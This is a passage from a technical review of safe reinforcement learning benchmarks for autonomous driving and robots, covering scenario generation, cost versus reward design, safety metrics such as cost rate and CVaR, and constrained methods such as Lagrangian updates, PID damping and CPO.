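With the randomisation options switched on, the seed determines not only the road but also the number and width of its lanes and the model of car that the policy drives. In the documentation's example, the first 50 training scenarios each have two or three lanes and a different lane width, and they use five models of car between them. Another version of the environment varies the car's engine, brakes, mass, steering and grip. The documentation suggests training a policy on cars with good grip and testing it on cars with less, which changes the physics but not the kinds of road.

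A seed identifies a scenario only in combination with the other settings, so a paper that gives only "seeds 0 to 199" has not specified its test set. If a user keeps the seed but raises the number of blocks from three to five, the new map often contains the old one, but the route is different. Changing the traffic density also changes the scenario. On ten example maps, the default density of 0.1 produced an average of 8 vehicles, and 0.5 produced 43.

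The seed also does not fully determine how traffic moves. On generated maps, a rule-based driver model controls the other vehicles. In the default mode, they stand still until the tested car comes near, then start driving and react to it. Two policies tested on the same seed start in the same situation, but the traffic can then develop differently because the policies drive differently.

Maps from held-out seeds can closely resemble training maps. Seven block types give 343 possible sequences of three blocks. If all were equally likely, about 95 per cent of three-block test maps would have the same sequence as at least one of 1,000 training maps, although the curves, exits and traffic would differ. Li and colleagues found large gaps in performance between training and test roads when the training set was small. A test on held-out seeds can show whether a policy copes with new arrangements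 of known parts, but not how it would handle a kind of junction that the generator does not produce.

### Recorded traffic scenes

Roads and traffic taken from real recordings avoid that last restriction, at least for what the recordings contain. Waymo and other self-driving car companies have published logs of their vehicles' trips, with detailed maps and the positions of other road users.

MetaDrive rebuilds a scene from such a log by first reconstructing the roads. The dataset describes each lane as a series of points along its centre line, and the simulator turns these points into lanes and connects them using the dataset's record of which lane leads into which. It then places the other vehicles where they were at the start of the recording. The user can have these vehicles repeat their recorded paths exactly, which is log replay, or let the rule-based driver model control them from their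 starting positions. According to MetaDrive's installation page, *An open-ended driving simulator with infinite scenes*, the example program uses replay by default, and one extra option makes the traffic reactive.

Li and colleagues had about 20,000 Waymo scenes but only about 100 from Argoverse, another public dataset, so they ran their experiments on Waymo alone, with up to 1,000 scenes for training and 100 for testing. They chose the test scenes by hand but took the training scenes from the raw data, so some training scenes were noisy or invalid. A difference between training and test scores therefore reflects scene quality as well as how well the policy generalises.

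Each dataset has its own format, which made it laborious to use several together. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and Feng, 2023) defines a common format for describing traffic scenes and converts recordings from Waymo, nuScenes, Lyft L5, Argoverse and nuPlan to it. Researchers can now train on scenes from one company's cars and test on another's without writing a new converter.

The reward changes in recorded scenes. The car earns reward for moving along the recorded car's path and loses some for straying sideways from it, pointing in a different direction or steering sharply at speed. By default, the simulator ends the episode and counts it as a road exit if the car is more than four metres from that path. This setting makes some safe behaviour look unsafe. If a policy moves two lanes over to avoid a stopped lorry, the simulator can count this as leaving the road, even though the car is still on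 asphalt.

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts this setup, using ScenarioNet to prepare MetaDrive scenes with reactive traffic. It takes 5,000 training and 1,000 validation scenes each from Waymo and nuPlan. The Waymo training scenes average 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians along a 130-metre route. The nuPlan scenes, all from Boston, average 52 vehicles and 22 pedestrians along 90 metres. A policy transferred from one set to the other therefore has to handle different amounts of traffic as well as different streets.

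Keswani and Bhattacharyya also reduced the lidar from 240 values to 120, added 12 values for the edges of the drivable area, and set the cost of a crash or a road exit at 2, so their costs are double what the documentation's default would give for the same behaviour. In their results, the expert driver reached the destination in every scene but still averaged a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. Some of that cost may come from converting the recordings, for example if the rebuilt road edge is slightly misplaced, so a cost of 0.1 in these scenes is not clear evidence that a policy drives badly.

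### Hand-built junctions and simpler tasks

Before researchers could generate or import thousands of roads, they mostly built a few by hand, and many still do. CARLA, the best-known simulator with realistic graphics, comes with ready-made towns. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA. It lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and an overall driving score as the most common measures. These do not include cost against a stated limit, so CARLA results can seldom be used to compare constrained methods.

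Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues built six scenarios for *How to Learn from Risk* (2022), which trained separate networks to estimate the usefulness and the risk of each action. Three are on a motorway: merging, driving along and taking a split. The other three are a left turn, a right turn and a roundabout, which they took from CARLA's Town03 and moved into SUMO, a traffic simulator without realistic graphics. In every scenario the car follows a set route from start to goal.

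The task is simpler than MetaDrive's in that the policy does not steer. It chooses whether to change lanes, adopt one of five target speeds up to 14 metres per second, or carry on as before, and the simulator moves the car along the lane. The car cannot leave the road, so it can fail only by colliding, taking a wrong turn or running out of time.

The roads and routes are fixed, but vehicles enter at random, at a rate that varies between entry points. Every three seconds, a vehicle ahead of the tested car makes an emergency stop, and others suddenly change their speed. Each vehicle's preferred speed is the speed limit times a random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 1 and clipped to between 0.4 and 2. About 38 per cent of vehicles therefore have a preferred speed of exactly 40 per cent of the limit, and about 10 per cent exactly twice the limit.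 No real road has traffic like this, but Schmidt and colleagues reported that the random braking and speed changes made the trained policies noticeably safer in early experiments, presumably because the policies could not rely on other drivers being predictable.

A collision ends the episode and has a cost of 1, so the average cost per episode is the share of episodes that end in a crash. A limit on this average is much easier to interpret than a limit on time in collision. Schmidt and colleagues set the limit at 0.001 for their own method, or one crash in 1,000 episodes.

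SafeRL-Kit includes an even simpler test. A four-wheeled race car drives along a straight avenue, earning reward for progress and receiving a cost of 1 at every step in which it exceeds 1.5 metres per second. The policy observes the car's position, speed and direction. There is no other traffic and there are no obstacles, so the task cannot test whether a policy recognises danger. Zhang and colleagues included it because a car can break the speed limit at almost every step, which quickly shows whether a method can reduce frequent costs.

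SafeRL-Kit's second test is MetaDrive's safety version with twice the traffic density and with leaving the road added to the cost. The goal is no unsafe steps, and most of the algorithms have a cost limit of 0.1, whereas Li and colleagues allowed 1. A policy that meets the limit in Li and colleagues' experiments could therefore fail in SafeRL-Kit even if it drove exactly as well.

HighwayEnv and CommonRoad-RL each supply a range of small scenarios. HighwayEnv offers motorway, merging, roundabout and intersection tasks with simple graphics and fast simulation. CommonRoad-RL draws on a public library in which every scenario has its own identifier, so researchers can specify exactly which ones they used.

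### Separate cost or a penalty in the reward

These environments treat collisions differently, and this determines which methods can use them without modification. If a collision only lowers the reward, a constrained method has no cost to compare with its limit.

| Environment | Separate cost | Collision in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, generated roads | 1 per unsafe step | −5 by default |
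| MetaDrive, recorded scenes | 1 per unsafe step | −1 by default |
| Six SUMO scenarios of Schmidt and colleagues | 1 per crash | −100 |
| SafeRL-Kit, speed limit | 1 per step above the limit | No collisions possible |
| HighwayEnv | Usually none | Penalty |
| MetaUrban | 1 per collision step | −1 |

Most HighwayEnv tasks reward speed and penalize collisions. HighwayEnv's developers deliberately leave more detailed aspects of safe driving out of the reward. For instance, they do not reward a car for keeping its distance from the vehicle in front, because they expect it to learn this from the risk that the other vehicle may brake at any time. This is a reasonable way to study whether careful driving emerges from a simple goal, but a researcher who wants to test a limit on tailgating must first write a cost function for it.

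Several environments count a collision in both the reward and the cost. MetaUrban is a later simulator from the MetaDrive group for small vehicles and robots on pavements. According to its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, it returns a separate cost and also subtracts 1 from the reward for each step in collision. Schmidt and colleagues did the same with a much larger penalty, which they said gives algorithms without a safety constraint a chance to find safe behaviour too.

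Including a crash penalty in the reward makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but it changes what is being compared. An ordinary algorithm trained on this reward is already a penalty method with a fixed weight. If a constrained method is only slightly safer, the constraint may have added little, or the penalty may already have prevented most of the unsafe behavior. The return also no longer measures only driving performance, since a policy can raise it by crashing less without getting anywhere faster.

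### Changes between versions

Even two groups that choose the same environment and settings may not run the same test, because developers keep changing the software. Li and colleagues found this with their own simulator, MetaDrive. In one part of their paper, 10 to 40 cars learn to drive at the same time through crowded places such as roundabouts, intersections and toll gates. They note that updates to the simulator made their results, from MetaDrive 0.2.5, differ from those in an earlier paper on the same task. Several people worked on both papers and so were well placed to spot the cause, but another group could easily have attributed the difference to its algorithm.

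Scenario seeds are especially vulnerable to software updates. A seed only starts a sequence of random numbers, which the map generator turns into blocks, parameters and sockets. If an update adds a block type or draws the numbers in a different order, the same seed can produce a different road. Recorded scenes are more robust because they store the road and the original traffic as data. An update can still change how a car brakes on that road, how reactive vehicles respond and which events add to the cost.

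Old and new versions of MetaDrive are both still in use. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *metadrive-simulator*, listed version 0.4.3 as the newest in September 2026, with 71 per cent of the previous quarter's downloads. Four releases from the 0.2 series, which dates from the time of the original paper, still made up about one download in eight. These figures include automatic installations by testing software, so they overstate the number of users. The developers, who publish their code as metadriverse, were still updating the simulator in October 2024.

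HighwayEnv's *Release Notes* (2026) describe version 1.12, from July 2026, as a big release with a fix to vehicle behaviour and a new general version of the merging task. The fix is an improvement, but it also changes the test for every policy that drives among the simulated vehicles. Scores from before and after the release can differ even if the policy, road and seed are the same. The only reliable way to compare an old method with a new one is to rerun both in the same version.

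## How safety is scored and what the scores leave out

When two methods run in the same environment and software version and are scored on reward alone, the policy with the higher return ranks higher. A separate cost signal makes the ranking harder, because one policy may reach more goals while the other causes less harm, and the harm may occur during training or afterwards.

### Return, cost and cost rate

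Before Safety Gym, some groups compared training curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer spikes above the cost limit, while others counted every unsafe event during training. Ray and colleagues proposed a common protocol with three measurements:

- The final return is the average return per episode at the end of training.
- The final cost is the average cost per episode at the end of training.
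- The cost rate, $\rho_c$, is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps.

The cost rate covers all of training, including the agent's first random movements. If each episode lasts $T_{\text{ep}}$ steps, the average cost per training episode is within the limit $d$ when $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} \le d$. With Ray and colleagues' settings, this requires a cost rate of at most 0.025.

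The cost rate matters most when the agent learns in the real world, where a collision during training does real damage. Ray and colleagues expect robots to do more of their learning there because simulators reproduce people poorly. If a robot trains entirely in a simulator and is deployed only after training, the cost rate measures only simulated harm.

They chose a rate over a total to make runs of different lengths easier to compare, but they concede that early harm can count for less in a long run. Suppose a robot trains in episodes of 1,000 steps and averages a cost of 100 per episode for the first 1,000 episodes and 20 afterwards. After 10,000 episodes its cost rate is 0.028, which is too high. After 20,000 episodes the rate is 0.024, which is acceptable, although the number of unsafe steps has grown from 280,000 to 480,000.

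Ray and colleagues also concede that the cost rate can hide oscillation. A run that swings between costs of 0 and 50 per episode can have the same cost rate as one that stays at the limit of 25, but stopping the first run at the wrong moment produces a policy with twice the permitted cost. They still consider the rate a good measure on balance, and they plot the cost per episode throughout training, which makes such swings visible. Papers that report only the cost rate don't show them.

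### Ranking and normalisation

The ranking rule puts meeting the cost limit ahead of return. A policy with a return of 20 and a cost of 26 ranks below one with a return of 1 and a cost of 24, because only the second meets the limit. When two policies meet the limit after equally long training, one dominates the other if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither ranks above the other.

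Returns and costs vary in scale from one environment to another, so Ray and colleagues divide each result by PPO's:

$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{E}}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^{E} - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{E}}$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the tested agent's final return and cost, the superscript $E$ marks PPO's results in environment $E$, and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The middle formula gives the normalised violation, which is the agent's excess cost over the limit as a share of PPO's excess.

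Suppose PPO ends with a return of 20 and a cost of 75, the tested agent ends with a return of 10 and a cost of 35, and the cost limit is 25. The agent's normalised return is 10/20 = 0.5. Its excess cost is 10 and PPO's is 50, so its normalised violation is 10/50 = 0.2. Compared with PPO, the agent cuts the excess cost by four-fifths but the total cost by only about half, and it still exceeds the limit.

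To compare algorithms, Ray and colleagues average these scores over environments and training seeds. Because the violation cannot fall below zero, a very low cost in one environment cannot offset an excess in another. For the same reason, chance variation between training runs can raise the average violation. If one run ends at a cost of 20 and another at 30, their mean cost is 25, but their average normalised violation in the example above is 0.05. Ray and colleagues therefore ask for an average violation of zero "or within noise of zero", but do not specify how much noise is acceptable.

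The formula breaks down when PPO already meets the limit, as it does on some of the easiest CRAX tasks. The denominator is then one millionth, so an agent with a cost of 26 gets a normalised violation of one million.

Tomilin and colleagues summarise their CRAX results with two measures. "Wins" is the number of environments in which a method earned the highest reward among methods with a cost below 25. "Safe%" is the percentage of environments in which its cost was below 25. Both are easy to read, but neither shows how much a method's reward exceeded the others' or how far its cost was from 25. A method with a cost of 24 in every environment has a Safe% of 100, the same as a method with no cost at all, while a method with a cost of 26 in every environment has a Safe% of 0.

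### Success, crash and off-road rates

Driving studies often report how trips ended. Li and colleagues define the success rate as the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination, the crash rate as the share in which it hits another vehicle, and the traffic-rule violation rate as the share in which it leaves the road. They prefer the success rate to the return for comparing performance on new roads, because a perfect trip on a long road earns much more reward than a perfect trip on a short one.

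A crash rate is easier to understand than a cost, but it depends on route length. A crash in 2 per cent of trips means one every 15 kilometres if each trip is 300 metres long, and one every 150 kilometres if each is 3 kilometres long. A crash rate also gives a light scrape the same weight as a head-on collision.

In the safety version of MetaDrive, a collision does not end the episode, so the success rate measures only how often the car reaches its destination. A car that hits three barriers on the way still counts as a success. In Li and colleagues' safety experiment, the method with the highest success rate, 80 per cent, had an average cost of 3.4, more than three times the limit.

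### What a unit of cost stands for

Much of the cost in Safety Gym comes from hazard zones that have no physical effect on the robot. Ray and colleagues connect this cost to preventing injuries through the safety engineering principle that making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. A factory, for example, may forbid people to enter the area around a machine and record every breach, even though most breaches hurt nobody.

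There is a good case for counting dangerous situations as well as accidents. But whether fewer safety breaches lead to fewer injuries, which can be checked in a factory, can't be checked in a simulated room where the zones are harmless. Halving the cost score in Safety Gym is therefore not evidence that a real robot would have half as many accidents.

The combined cost also treats unequal harms as equal. A policy can spend more steps hitting moving objects and still stay within its limit by spending fewer steps in hazard zones. Ray and colleagues chose to combine the costs for their experiments, but a CMDP can instead set a limit for each of Safety Gym's separate costs. For example, a designer could permit 20 steps per episode in hazard zones and no contact with moving objects. The designer then has to choose every limit, and a method that meets one limit but exceeds another is harder to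 rank.

Even with a single kind of harm, a limit of 25 routinely permits violations. Ray and colleagues argue that constraints suit safety requirements because reducing harm below a certain level usually doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. For hitting pedestrians that level is zero, though it may be higher for time spent near a hot machine.

A benchmark can still use 25 to test whether a method stays within a stated limit. The result is weak evidence of how the method would perform with a limit close to zero, because unsafe events would then be rare and the agent would have few examples to learn from. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that neither store past experience nor learn a model of the environment must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. PPO is one of these algorithms, so a constrained version of it is unlikely to learn a difficult task with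 almost no harm during training.

### Policies that meet the limit by doing little

A robot that never leaves a safe starting position has a cost of zero, so the ranking rule places it above a robot that reaches many goals at a cost of 26. No policy with a higher cost rate can dominate the first robot either, however many goals it reaches.

On the six constrained environments with Doggo, a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian almost met the constraint limit without learning to do the task. Its average normalised violation was 0.02, and its normalised return was 0.0.

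Li and colleagues' driving results include a more misleading case, a policy trained by behaviour cloning, which copies recorded human driving. It had the lowest average cost of any method, 1.0, and was the only one to meet their limit of 1, but it reached the destination in just 1 per cent of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian, a constrained method that adjusts a penalty on cost during training, had a cost of 1.9 and reached the destination in 71 per cent.

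MetaDrive's reward is roughly the number of metres driven, so cost can also be roughly compared by distance. The cloned policy had a reward of about 102 and a cost of about 1 per 100 metres, while SAC-Lagrangian had a reward of 324 and a cost of about 0.6 per 100 metres. The margins of error are wide, but the cloned policy, which looked safest per episode, was probably no safer per metre.

A summary such as Safe% would give a motionless robot a perfect score. Full results tables report return or success alongside cost, so a careful reader of them will notice a policy that does nothing. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing the costs of policies that have similar returns on the same task.

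Their results also show that a low return does not guarantee a low cost. In one training run on the harder Goal task with the Point robot, SAC-Lagrangian ended with a return of zero, meaning the robot made no useful progress, and an average cost of 51, which was over the limit.

### Rare disasters behind an average

The most basic objection to expected cost is that very different policies can have the same average. Suppose one policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another has a cost of 500 in one episode out of twenty and no cost in the rest. Both average 25, so both meet the usual limit exactly.

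One measure that separates them is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming use the worst 10 per cent. They run each policy for 100 test episodes, sort the costs from lowest to highest, and average the last ten:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

Here $C_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest cost. For the steady policy, the result is 25. The erratic policy typically has five episodes in 100 with a cost of 500, so its ten worst episodes are those five and five with no cost, and their average is 250.

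| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 250 |
| Share of episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 5% |
| Highest cost in any episode | 25 | 500 |
| Share of episodes with any unsafe step | 100% | 5% |

The last row reverses the order. No measure of the cost distribution can show which policy is safer until someone specifies what a unit of cost represents. If an unsafe step means wear on a gearbox, the erratic policy may be worse, because 500 unsafe steps in a row could destroy the gearbox. But the steady policy is much worse if an unsafe step means hitting a pedestrian, because it hits someone on every trip.

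The average still makes sense for harms that add up, such as a fine for each minute over a speed limit. Over many episodes, these two policies would incur the same total in fines. The average is also convenient because cost then has the same mathematical form as return, so existing algorithms can handle both.

No safety measure can reveal a failure that is too rare to occur in the test, and BARN's 50 courses can miss rare failures for the same reason. If a policy is in danger throughout one episode in every 200 and incurs no cost in the others, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of CRAX's 128 test episodes will include the danger. The average cost, CVaR and highest observed cost would then all be zero.

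### Constraints on more than the average

Instead of measuring the worst episodes only after training, a designer can build a stricter requirement into the problem. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common kinds of constraint and show how they relate to one another. The main alternatives to a limit on average total cost, together with CVaR, are:

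- A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome, such as a total cost above 25. If the permitted probability is 1 per cent, the steady policy passes and the erratic one fails. If it is 5 per cent, both pass, and the erratic policy would still pass if its bad episodes cost 1,000 instead of 500.
- A CVaR constraint limits the average of the worst episodes, so it also reflects how bad they are. With a limit of 25 on the worst 10 per cent, the erratic policy fails by a factor of ten.
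- An expected per-step constraint limits the average cost at each time step, taken across episodes. It may not separate the two policies. If their unsafe steps are equally likely to fall anywhere in an episode of 1,000 steps, both have an average cost of 0.025 at every step.
- An almost-sure cumulative constraint requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. The steady policy passes and the erratic one fails.
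- An almost-sure per-step constraint applies a limit to every step with probability 1. If the limit is zero, both policies fail. The limit can also change over time, like the speed limit along a road.

The survey also explains when an ordinary limit on the average offers protection against rare events. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps:

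$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

If the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.01, at most 1 per cent of episodes contain one. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because it only shows that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most 25, and no probability can exceed 1. Li and colleagues' limit of 1 gives no guarantee either, but Schmidt and colleagues' limit of 0.001 does. Much of the objection to averages therefore applies only when the limit is high.

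An almost-sure constraint requires the agent to keep the total cost of every episode within the limit. Wachi and colleagues show that this cumulative constraint is equivalent to a series of per-step constraints, which they consider easier to handle in both theory and practice. Without discounting, the agent starts the episode with an allowance of 25 and subtracts each cost as it occurs, and the next cost must always fit within what remains.

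No finite test can confirm that a policy meets such a constraint, because rare violations may not occur during the test. The highest observed cost also tends to rise with the number of episodes, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number.

### What stricter requirements cost

The survey notes that stricter constraints usually reduce reward. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on the easier Goal tasks with the Point and Car robots. Their motivating example is a Mars rover, where one violation can end the mission even if the rover meets its limit on average. They set a cost limit of 20 for each episode and reported the highest episode cost alongside the average.

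TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limit both during and after training, as did two methods that constrain average cost. Sauté RL, which is designed to keep every episode within the limit, was much safer but still exceeded it in some episodes. Wachi and Hashimoto's own method, MASE, kept every episode within the limit but ended with less reward than the other methods.

MASE meets the worst-case limit partly through an emergency stop. When it cannot find an action that it predicts to be safe, it ends the episode and returns the robot to its starting state. A simulated robot can be reset like this at any moment, unlike a car on a motorway. The experiment shows that a robot in Safety Gym can meet a worst-case limit if it has a safe way out of every situation.

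Tetteh and Fleming tested five constrained methods on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, but ran all five on only one of them. In the nine combinations of method and task, CVaR for the worst 10 per cent of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25.

These figures are limited evidence against using averages, because eight of the nine combinations also broke the limit on average and were therefore already unsafe by the ordinary score. The exception was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on the easier Goal task, which had an average cost of 19 over three training runs but a CVaR of 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods. A serious problem was not visible in the average here, but one combination does not show how often this happens. Each run's CVaR also depends on just ten episodes, so it is more sensitive to chance than the average over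 all 100.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in rooms with many hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the return approached zero, yet the worst episodes on the Goal task still averaged a cost of more than about 130. The results were better on tasks where a walking or running robot must obey a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst initial CVaR, several methods brought it within the cost limit without losing most of their return. One of these was a standard Lagrangian method trained with a lower cost limit than the one used in the test.

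They argue that a method can control its worst episodes when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. A running robot can do this by staying slightly below the speed limit, while a robot crossing a crowded room may have few safe routes to the goal. This explanation fits their results, but when they tested it directly by varying the number of hazards in the Goal task, they used only one training seed.

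*SteinGate* (2026) changes what the method learns to avoid by applying a function to each episode's total cost and constraining the average of the result. The designer can choose a function that gives extra weight to high totals, or one that converts the total into a risk of failure between 0 and 1. This makes the method flexible, but papers that use different functions will report risks that are not comparable.

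*BCPPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary limit on average cost and adds a penalty based on uncertainty. It trains several networks to predict future cost, each on a different random selection of the data, and penalises actions on which their predictions disagree. Disagreement can indicate that the agent has little experience of a situation. It is not the probability of a disaster, and BCPPO does not treat it as one, so a test would still have to measure the worst episodes separately.

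Standard practice has changed little. Tomilin and colleagues describe a limit on expected cost as the field's most widely adopted approach and use it for CRAX, although they note that users can extend the software to other kinds of constraint. A steady policy and an erratic one with the same average cost would get the same main safety score on CRAX.

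## The constrained methods tested in these environments

Most of the methods tested this way add a rule about cost to one of three standard learning algorithms, none of which uses the cost on its own. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and PPO both run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much more return it leads to than the policy's average choice in the same state. They then make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Both restrict each update because a large change can make a neural-network policy much worse. TRPO limits the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved. PPO clips its objective, so with a clip setting of 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not improve the objective any further.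 Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores past steps and reuses them many times. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows an action, and it gives the policy a bonus for keeping some randomness.

### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method puts a price on cost and adjusts the price during training. Let $J_r(\theta)$ be the average return of a policy whose network has the weights $\theta$, and $J_c(\theta)$ its average cost. In this notation, the problem that Ray and colleagues solve is

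$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\theta,\lambda) = J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\theta) - d\bigr)$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. The inner minimisation is what enforces the limit. If a policy has a cost of 35 and the limit is 25, the bracket equals 10, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ as low as one likes. If the cost is 20, the bracket equals −5, so the lowest value of $L$ comes from $\lambda = 0$ and is simply the return. A policy over the limit therefore scores minus infinity and a policy within it scores its return, so the outer maximisation picks the best policy within the limit.

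PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian approximate this by alternating between two small steps. They first improve the policy with the usual PPO or TRPO update, using the combined advantage $A_r - \lambda A_c$, where $A_r$ is an action's advantage for reward and $A_c$ its advantage for cost. Then they move $\lambda$ down the slope of $L$. That slope is $-(J_c - d)$, which gives the update

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

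with a step size $\eta$. SAC-Lagrangian trains one critic for return and another for cost, and its policy learns to prefer actions for which the first prediction minus $\lambda$ times the second is high. It can update $\lambda$ in the same way, but it needs the cost of recent episodes for this, because many of the stored steps come from older policies.

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01, $\lambda$ starts at zero, and the average cost in four successive batches is 60, 40, 15 and 30:

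1. At a cost of 60, $\lambda = 0 + 0.01 \times 35 = 0.35$.
2. At a cost of 40, $\lambda = 0.35 + 0.01 \times 15 = 0.50$.
3. At a cost of 15, $\lambda = 0.50 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0.40$.
4. At a cost of 30, $\lambda = 0.40 + 0.01 \times 5 = 0.45$.

The multiplier lags behind the cost. It peaks at 0.50, after the cost has fallen by a third, and is still higher at a cost of 15 than it was at a cost of 60. By then it has pushed the policy's cost further below the limit than necessary, which reduces reward. As the multiplier falls, the cost rises above the limit again.

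### Damping the multiplier with PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced these swings to the update rule. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, an approach control engineers call integral control. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast.

A small model shows the effect. Let $x$ be the average cost, and suppose that learning to earn reward pushes it up at a steady rate of 1 while the price pushes it down at a rate of $\lambda$. With a dot for the rate of change over training and $K_I$ in the role of the step size,

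$$\dot{x} = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = K_I\,(x - d)$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives $\ddot{x} = -K_I(x - d)$, the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. As long as $\lambda$ stays above zero, the cost swings around the limit for ever. Stooke and colleagues add a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current excess. In the model, this changes the equation to

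$$\ddot{x} + K_P\,\dot{x} + K_I\,(x - d) = 0$$

The middle term acts like friction, and the swings die out. A third term responds to how quickly the excess is changing. Together they make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the same device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. For separate updates, with $e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ as the excess, it takes the form

$$\lambda_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_I\sum_{i\le k} e_i + K_P\,e_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Bigr)$$

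With all three constants at 0.01 and no change counted at the first update, the four costs above give these multipliers:

| Cost | Integral only | With proportional term | With both extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

With the proportional term, the price is highest when the cost is highest and starts to fall as soon as the cost does. The derivative term goes further and almost removes the price while the cost is dropping quickly. Stooke and colleagues describe this term as predictive but warn that it may be prone to instability. (The table holds the four costs fixed. In a real run, each price would lead to different costs at the next update.)

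In one training example, with a four-legged robot on the easier Button task and a cost limit of 200, the cost oscillated throughout under the ordinary update, and PID control damped the oscillation. However, *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on its tasks, even after much tuning.

The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the units of reward. If a designer doubles every reward, $\lambda$ must also double to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues propose a second technique that makes the controller insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, so its settings need less tuning.

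In theory, Lagrangian training converges to the best policy within the limit. The proofs that Stooke and colleagues cite require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to each value of the multiplier. Training may therefore pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect, and the guarantee covers only the end of training. Using a neural network breaks the assumption behind these proofs, because a few gradient steps per batch only partly adapt the policy to the current multiplier. Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier can then drift away from the correct value even if it starts there.

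Even the correct penalty for unsafe behavior may not be enough. In the two-place example from the introduction, the best permitted policy scores the same as unsafe ones under that penalty.

### CPO and the trust region

A Lagrangian method raises the price after the cost has gone over the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) aims to keep every intermediate policy within the limit as well. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from TRPO's update and add a constraint on the predicted cost:

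$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;& \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr] \\ \text{subject to}\;\;& J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta\end{aligned}$$

In both expectations, the states come from the old policy's episodes and the actions come from the new policy. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one for the predictions to be usable. If the old policy has a cost of 20 and the limit is 25, CPO can accept a new policy only if the predicted cost increase is at most 5.

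CPO has to predict the cost because measuring it would require running every candidate policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the prediction matches the true cost in value and slope at the current policy. The prediction is therefore accurate for very small steps, but it can fail for larger ones because the new policy visits different states. For example, a robot that learns to cut a corner enters a part of the room that the old policy never visited, and the prediction uses no data from there.

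Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit after one update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J_c$ is the discounted cost, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest magnitude of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction equals about 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$. If $\epsilon_c$ is only 0.1, the bound permits an excess of 140. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1, so the bound does not restrict it in this case. To reduce the permitted excess to 1, $\delta$ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, and training would make almost no progress. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that guarantees safety at every step, but they replaced it with CPO because the stricter update's steps would be too small.

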